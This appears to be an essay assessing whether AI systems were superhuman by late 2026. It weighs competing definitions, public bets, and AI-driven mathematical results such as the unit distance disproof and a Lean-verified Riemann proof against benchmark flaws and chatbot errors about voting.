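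The most discussed proposal of 2026 came from two philosophers and two colleagues in linguistics and machine learning. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, argued that language models have general intelligence. They did not rely on one decisive test. As Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California, they set out three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence:

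| Tier | Evidence | Do language models meet it, according to Chen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | basic literacy and adequate conversation | yes |
| Expert | gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | yes |
| Superhuman | revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | they do not claim this |

Those who think superhuman AI can be built could cite, for the lowest tier, a March 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. They also argue more generally that we credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that it would be unfair to demand more of a machine.

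The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects, in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that right answers are better evidence of intelligence in a human than in a machine. A giant lookup table could give all the right answers without any intelligence. When a human gives them, we also know that a human brain produced them, and Maudlin thinks we are right to use that knowledge. His example does not affect a definition of superhuman AI based on performance, but he is right that we can infer more from a human's answers. Someone who passes a law exam can almost certainly also follow a film and plan a holiday, because those abilities go together in people. Nobody knows which abilities go together in a machine, so a machine has to show more of them directly.

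In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give an example of how a system can have one ability without a related one. When people and language models judged the reliability of news sources, their final verdicts often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, the people tended to withhold judgement while the models tended to sound confident, a difference that a test made up of clear cases would not have shown.

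*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It argues that we know that language models work by predicting fragments of text, and that this explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. To establish AGI, a machine would have to behave in ways that its known mechanism cannot fully explain. No machine could meet this standard if its engineers understood it well enough, and people might fail it too if neuroscientists ever explained the brain.

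Other critics say that Chen and colleagues chose a convenient standard. The standard starts from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Daniel Story points out on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues later call it anthropocentric to require a body, although their own standard is based on human ability. A commenter on Leiter Reports complains that they do not expect AI to match number theorists at number theory, on the grounds that no human has mastered every subject, even though the machine has far more data and memory than any human.

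That last complaint is a fair comment on superhuman AI, but Chen and colleagues did not claim to have found any. They say general intelligence does not require superintelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026) notes that their use of the term AGI blurs this distinction, because people often use it interchangeably with "superintelligence". Even their superhuman tier fits the working definition poorly. A machine that made one revolutionary discovery and could do nothing else would meet that tier's evidence requirement, but one that beat the best experts at nearly every ordinary job might not.

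### Bets and forecasts

Bets make people write down what would change their minds. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, published the terms of theirs. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

1. follow a new film and answer questions about it
2. do the same with a new novel
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything
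4. master the basics of almost any new video game within hours
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
7. write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
8. write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
10. turn proofs written for mathematicians into a form that a computer can check.

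AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human help. Brundage loses if AI fails at more than two tasks, so it has to succeed at one or more of these three. A panel of judges whom both men accept will decide, and may take months to do so. The two have since clarified some terms. For instance, they now suggest using twenty papers from different areas of mathematics for the proofs, and AI must convert all of them.

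If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to one of Brundage's choice. At those odds, the bet is worth making for Brundage only if he thinks he has at least a 91% chance of winning. Marcus could have accepted it while expecting to lose, so it is almost no evidence of his confidence. In early 2025, before most of the progress described so far, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. The bet is still open.

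Neither result would settle whether superhuman AI is possible. Most of the tasks do not require AI to beat the best humans, and Marcus could win because AI fails three of them, even if engineers fix those failures in 2028.

Another sceptic has already conceded a bet. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu $750 against $250 that by 2030 no AI would be able to write, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top journals. Litt was therefore treating the chance of such an AI as less than 25%. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he conceded in August 2026, after OpenAI announced ten new results. The condition had not yet been met, but he expected it to be met very soon.

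His reasons are more informative than the result. He had wrongly assumed that an AI able to write one such paper could write any of them. The models still lacked many of a mathematician's skills, but they were so far ahead in others that they could do without the missing ones. A test that would have shown broad mathematical ability in a person showed a narrower ability in a machine, which is another example of Maudlin's point about inference.

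The Riemann hypothesis was an informal test of the same sort. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that over three decades people had named it in advance as the sign of dangerously advanced AI. That rules out enthusiasts having picked a problem because it suited a machine. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in about 2035. But nobody had specified how much human help would be acceptable, so the two sides can still disagree about what the proof shows.

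### Two ways to cheat

A sceptic can avoid ever being wrong by demanding more after each AI success. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, chess stood for thinking until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and GPT-4.5 barely made the news when it passed the Turing test in 2025. Aaronson calls this a "neverending shell game", in which people say that of course AI can do the latest thing, deny that they ever doubted it, and name something else that would impress them. He suggests asking what we would have thought twenty years ago if shown today's news.

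People twenty years ago may have been wrong about what a task requires. Many believed that only a generally intelligent machine could play great chess. Then a machine played great chess and could do nothing else, which showed that chess did not require general intelligence, so it was reasonable to stop using it as a test. People who change the test should admit that their old prediction failed and write down the new test before a machine passes it.

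Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory. He argues that it relied on Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and on a huge library of earlier mathematics, for which medicine and business have no equivalent. He had already predicted in 2024 that methods of this kind would help mathematics more than other fields, which suggests that he isn't raising the bar in response to the proof. The terms of his bet with Brundage are also public, so anyone can hold him to them.

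Enthusiasts can cheat in the opposite direction, by lowering the definition until some existing system meets it. They can call a machine superhuman because it beats average people, or count only the tasks it does well. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI this way, and they link the weaker definitions to commercial incentives. Money can depend on whether a system is called AGI. Microsoft's special access to OpenAI's technology was due to change once OpenAI said it had reached AGI, and in October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of experts would have to verify any such claim. The panel helps only if it has a fixed standard to apply, and OpenAI's definition, which refers to "most economically valuable work", doesn't list the tasks.

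Both kinds of cheating are harder when people say beforehand which observations would count, and against what. For the four premises of the sceptical argument, some of them are:

| Observation | Premise | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| One system passes the whole test described above | A barrier blocks every route to general ability | refutes it, and the conclusion too |
| One system beats the best experts at many unrelated kinds of work, but not at long projects | Machines' superiority is narrow | refutes it, or nearly |
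| Practice at mathematics and programming also makes systems much better at law and management | Narrow superiority is no step towards general superiority | weakens it |
| Systems master each new subject only after engineers train them on it | Narrow superiority is no step towards general superiority | strengthens it |
| Somebody finds a theorem or physical law that passes all four checks, and it survives scrutiny | A barrier blocks every route to general ability | establishes it |
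| For decades, machines stay far behind experts on newly written tasks while their scores on old tests rise | A barrier blocks every route to general ability | strengthens it, but does not prove it |
| Forecasting bots pull well ahead of professional forecasters | There is little room above the human level | weakens it, at least for forecasting |
| In one field after another, machines draw level with the best people and then stop improving | There is little room above the human level | strengthens it |
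| A company misses the date it announced for superhuman AI | none | counts only against the company's forecasts |
| Governments ban the research, or investors stop paying for it | none | could keep superhuman AI from existing without showing that it is impossible |

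## What AI systems had done by December 2026

In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that the best AI systems could solve problems at about the level of a math contest, according to the essayist Alberto's newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge. By late November, a mathematician and an AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. That same autumn, chatbots were giving voters wrong information about how to vote. Judging whether such a record meets any definition of "superhuman" requires knowing how wide a range of work each result covers, how it compares with what the best people can do, and how much people helped.

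### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős found that a suitably rescaled grid gives $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$, where $C$ is a constant. The term $C/\log\log n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could give substantially more pairs.

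On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of $n$, there are arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. The improvement is small at ordinary sizes, since $n^{0.014}$ is about 25 even when $n$ is $10^{100}$, but under the conjecture no fixed improvement in the exponent was possible.

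The points of a square grid correspond to the numbers $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a sequence of richer number systems that produce many more pairs of points exactly one unit apart. Specialists in algebraic number theory already knew how to build such systems but had not expected them to matter for a question about points in a plane.

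People contributed little to the discovery itself. OpenAI says it was testing the model, a general-purpose one with no special training for mathematics, on a collection of Erdős's problems. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) report in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the model produced the mathematics in one shot. People then used another OpenAI program to improve the presentation. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by computer scientists, names one person who ran the model and two who verified the result. Nine outside mathematicians, including Sawin, later simplified and generalised the argument.

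Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, says nobody had found it before because a mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something Erdős always believed, think other number systems worth exploring, and know enough of the relevant theory to see that the approach would work. He attributes the AI's success to its superhuman patience and its familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

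Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture instead. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea.

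To make this more precise, he suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, roughly as

$$2^k + t$$

where

- $k$ is the length of the hints in bits
- $t$ is the time the expert needs once they have the hints.

The term $2^k$ is there because an expert without the hints could try every possible one, which would take about a thousand attempts for 10 bits and about a trillion for 40. Gowers guesses that the unit distance disproof needs only short hints, such as "look for a counterexample", and that the best human work on a related Erdős problem would have needed much longer ones. If so, a machine could have succeeded by trying many possibilities where people had given up or never started.

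Gowers called this wild speculation, and he did not expect the limit to last. In May he bet that AI mathematics was not about to reach a plateau. He wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a human had submitted it.

Erik Hoel raises a different doubt in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly*, arguing that a discovery shows a new model is more able than its predecessors only if they could not have made it. The mathematician Xiao Ma got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to reproduce the disproof after telling it little more than that one existed. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes how a team of agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, reached the same central idea after 15 rounds of exploration. Hoel is right that these results weaken the case for a sudden leap in May, but they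 also make it hard to dismiss the disproof as a lucky guess by one secret model.

### From one result to hundreds

The pace picked up in July. According to Alberto, a public OpenAI model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a fifty-year-old problem about networks, in about an hour. Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's model Fable had disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when systems of polynomial formulas can be reversed. The mathematician Terence Tao thought it "highly unlikely" that the model had found the counterexample by brute force. On 1 August OpenAI published ten results from an unreleased model. Finding all ten would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's public prices.

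In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem and wrote out its results in full in the proof-checking language Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). In October it released hundreds more results at once. Torres (2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*'s count of 377, most of them from a single prompt, in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The journalist Kai Williams (2026) counts 706 in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

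Neither count gives a success rate, because nobody has published a matching list of failures. In August Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had tried other major problems without success. Some of the successes were also counterexamples, which suit a machine. As *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) notes, one example is enough to refute a general claim, while a proof has to cover every case. It adds that an AI disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture, announced in 2026, is allegedly invalid because the system used an object that the conjecture excludes and did not flag it. An expert may miss such an error, which is one reason machine checking became so important over the year.

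### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that the points where a certain function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood regular series. If this is true, the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as mathematicians could hope. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

In August Anthropic reported that it had asked Claude to prove the hypothesis. This first attempt failed but produced a lesser result about the function. Claude wrote up the result and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Alpöge was one of the two who did.

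The successful attempt took about six weeks. Zvi dates its start to 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, and its end to 16 November. Alpöge contributed much of the direction. He had been working to combine two ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation in the full problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He was amazed when Claude suggested repeating a certain construction a number of times equal to the square root of the length of the sum they were studying. He says he had little mastery of some of the mathematics in the later stages.

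Claude contributed more to the Riemann proof than a calculator would have, but it worked with a mathematician, and nobody knows whether it could have finished without him. The proof is better evidence of how advanced AI's mathematics can be, while the October results are better evidence that AI can work independently, because they came from single prompts.

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper. The next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified it as correct. They had established four things:

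- **The formal statement is right.** It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
- **It proves that statement and not a similar one.** Two independent tools compared them.
- **Every step is valid.** Several checking programs, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

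Others repeated the work. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that an independent checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the result depends on. The proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. The table of results in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that one such check took less than half an hour, so a sceptic with a large enough computer can repeat it.

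Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, partly so that they can use the ideas elsewhere, and a proof can be correct without explaining this. Rubinstein began a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. Its second draft was 265 pages long and still relied on the Lean code for thirteen steps. At the end of November, mathematicians were only starting to understand why the theorem was true.

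### Algorithms and codes

*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) gives a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, such as the cheapest set of cable links that joins a group of towns when the price of every possible link is known. The method's running time grows in proportion to the number of possible links. Any method has to look at every link at least once, so none can be faster by more than a constant factor. Computer scientists had wanted such a method for decades, although one that relies on random choices has existed since the 1990s.

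Scott Aaronson reports on his blog that the three authors credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra and say their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. People therefore chose the question and checked the answer, much as they did for the unit distance conjecture.

AI systems have also made discoveries in a more practical field, cryptography, which is the design of codes. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had taken less than half an hour to work out where some unexplained numbers in a widely used American standard came from. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. In November Google DeepMind announced that its agents, with guidance from human experts, had found two weaknesses in an outdated form of the RSA code. OpenAI and Anthropic have also told the US government about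 weaknesses they found, and said in a joint statement on 5 December that these pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies have restricted access to the details, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the discoveries were.

### How far scores can be trusted

Most claims about AI's abilities rest on benchmark scores, which are much weaker evidence than these results. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 real programming problems that companies used for years to advertise new models. Landgrebe and Smith write that OpenAI stopped reporting its scores in February 2026, when the best systems were scoring nearly 80%. OpenAI's staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the tests rejected solutions that worked. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, a strong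 sign that those solutions had been in their training data.

Leaks raise scores, and faulty tests lower them. About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are flawed. If the tests for all of them reject correct solutions, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 84%, and a model that scored higher would probably have memorised some of the answers. The audit mainly shows that the top scores were no longer a good measure of programming ability, though Landgrebe and Smith cite it as evidence against the models.

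SWE-bench Pro, a later test than SWE-bench Verified, includes private code to keep its answers from leaking into training data. Leading models scored about 23% on it at its release, when comparable models were scoring over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The new problems were also longer and harder, so the drop does not measure how much of the older score came from leaks.

Companies can inflate a ranking without any leak. Landgrebe and Smith cite research on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The research found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. If ten equally good versions each get a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

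None of this can explain away the Riemann proof. Nobody had a proof that could have leaked. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had shown colleagues a long draft of a different proof, written without AI, but Zvi reports that Masullo himself says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. Flawed marking can't explain the result either, because a set of independent programs checks every step. The proof does depend on the mathematics in Claude's training data, as a human proof depends on the author's education.

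### Where systems fell short

FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition launched in October, is designed to avoid the faults of older programming tests. It grades a software change on whether the project's maintainers would accept it. In the comparison Anthropic published in November, its own Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%. Maintainers also reject people's changes, so this score doesn't prove that the model is worse than a good programmer. But maintainers should accept more than about half the changes from a programmer who is superhuman at the whole job, unless the tasks are extraordinarily hard.

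Landgrebe and Smith blame AI-written code for high error rates and rising maintenance costs, but add in a footnote that language models are very effective in software engineering if somebody carefully reviews their output. In other words, the models are useful to programmers but can't reliably replace them, which fits the FrontierCode score.

The errors about voting are harder to excuse. In a test that NPR reported in November, seven chatbots answered practical questions about voting, and 14% of their October answers were wrong or out of date. Claude was wrong about one time in three and ChatGPT about one time in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit that ran the test says it got similar results on the ordinary website.

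These questions take no ingenuity to answer, and any careful clerk could have looked up the current facts on the official website. A model that relies on its training data can give last year's deadline without any sign of doubt, and voters have no automatic checker, like Lean for mathematical proofs, to catch the mistake.

The evidence on unfamiliar games is older. In May, Hoel wrote that AI could pass the bar exam but could not play a simple video game of an unfamiliar kind unless people built special software around it and stepped in to help. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this may no longer be true. If it is still true, it counts heavily against them, because a new game, like a new job, tests the ability to learn.

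Hoel also wrote that AI had surpassed good experts in chess and Go, but had not done so for most of the work in any large field, such as medicine, law or writing. By November, solving mathematical problems was an exception. He and Alberto agree that models still write poorly despite years of progress. Both write for a living and joke about their bias, as in the subtitle of Hoel's essay, "100% pure human copium".

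The successes are the weakest guide to how AI would do on long office and freelance projects. The Riemann proof took weeks, but an expert supervised it and the goal never changed. A freelance designer has to work out what a client wants from a vague message, cope when the client changes their mind, and notice when the budget no longer covers the plan. Of the tests described here, FrontierCode is the closest to such work, but it covers changes to software, not long-term work with clients and deadlines.

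The working definition of superhuman AI excludes physical work, but Alberto's explanation of why such work is hard for AI may also apply to some office work. He argues that nobody learns to drive a screw by reading a hundred manuals, because the knowledge is in the feel of the tool and has never been written down. Managers and salespeople also rely on know-how they can't put into words.

### Whether mathematics is another calculator

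A sceptic can read this record as showing that AI systems, like calculators, outperform people only at certain kinds of work, though on a larger scale. Alberto argues that mathematics is well suited to reinforcement learning because it is the most verifiable of the major fields of knowledge. Hoel thinks it also matters that mathematics is searchable. A system can try thousands of approaches to a conjecture and discard the failures, which isn't possible in surgery or diplomacy. Kai Williams says models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

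The opposite reading is based on how the systems did it. Unlike arithmetic, settling a conjecture that has been open for eighty years follows no fixed procedure. In May a general-purpose model chose an unpopular direction, found a connection between distant fields and completed a long argument. OpenAI expects the same abilities to be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the abilities it lists are also used outside mathematics.

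The role of checking also varied. The model produced the unit distance disproof in one shot, with no program flagging wrong steps along the way, and people checked it afterwards. Automatic checking during the work therefore can't explain that result, even if it explains the Riemann proof. Automatic checks probably helped to train the model, though, and the sceptic's case is strongest here, because skill gained that way may not carry over to work that is hard to check.

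Even an ability limited to problems with checkable answers would be much wider than a calculator's. Mathematics, algorithms and codes already differ from one another far more than addition differs from multiplication. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Zvi quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI itself. The claim that machines are superior only in narrow tasks is therefore hard to defend unless "narrow" covers every problem with a checkable answer. But the proofs are poor evidence about work whose results nobody can check quickly, and the errors about voting show that skill at checkable problems does not guarantee even ordinary reliability in such work.

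Mathematics also involves more than proving things. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, Brown said the model was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures. Anthropic has used AI to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check, which is valuable but adds no new theorem. Bloom regretted that the unit distance disproof brought no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. The Riemann proof may contain ideas of that kind, but mathematicians will have to understand it to find out.

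### The record and the definitions

The table goes by public evidence. AI companies also have models that they have not released, which may be better.

| Definition of "superhuman" | What the record shows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Better than every human at one task | Chess programs passed this mark long before 2026 | met |
| Chen and colleagues' superhuman tier: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | The Riemann proof, with an expert's guidance, and many lesser results, nearly all in mathematics and computing | partly met |
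| Subhuman-to-optimal scale, for mathematics alone | AI has solved problems that defeated everybody, but with an unknown success rate, and people still do much of the explaining and choose many of the questions | partly met |
| Subhuman-to-optimal scale, for every cognitive domain | Weaknesses in writing and in simple factual questions | unmet |
| Goldfeder and colleagues: able to learn to exceed people at any important human task | Fast progress where answers are checkable, with no demonstration for the rest | unmet |
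| Morris and colleagues' ASI: better than every human at most cognitive tasks | No comparison with the best people across most kinds of work | unmet |
| Bostrom: greatly better in virtually all domains of interest | Great superiority in a few domains | unmet |
| Good: far better than the cleverest person at all intellectual activities | A careful clerk is more reliable about voting | unmet |
| Genewein and colleagues' ASI: better than tens of thousands of experts at virtually all tasks | A few problems that had resisted generations of experts fell within weeks or hours | unmet |
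| Working definition: at least equal to the best human at nearly all cognitive tasks, as whole pieces of work | Superior at some hard problems, unreliable at some easy ones, and unproven on long projects without supervision | unmet |
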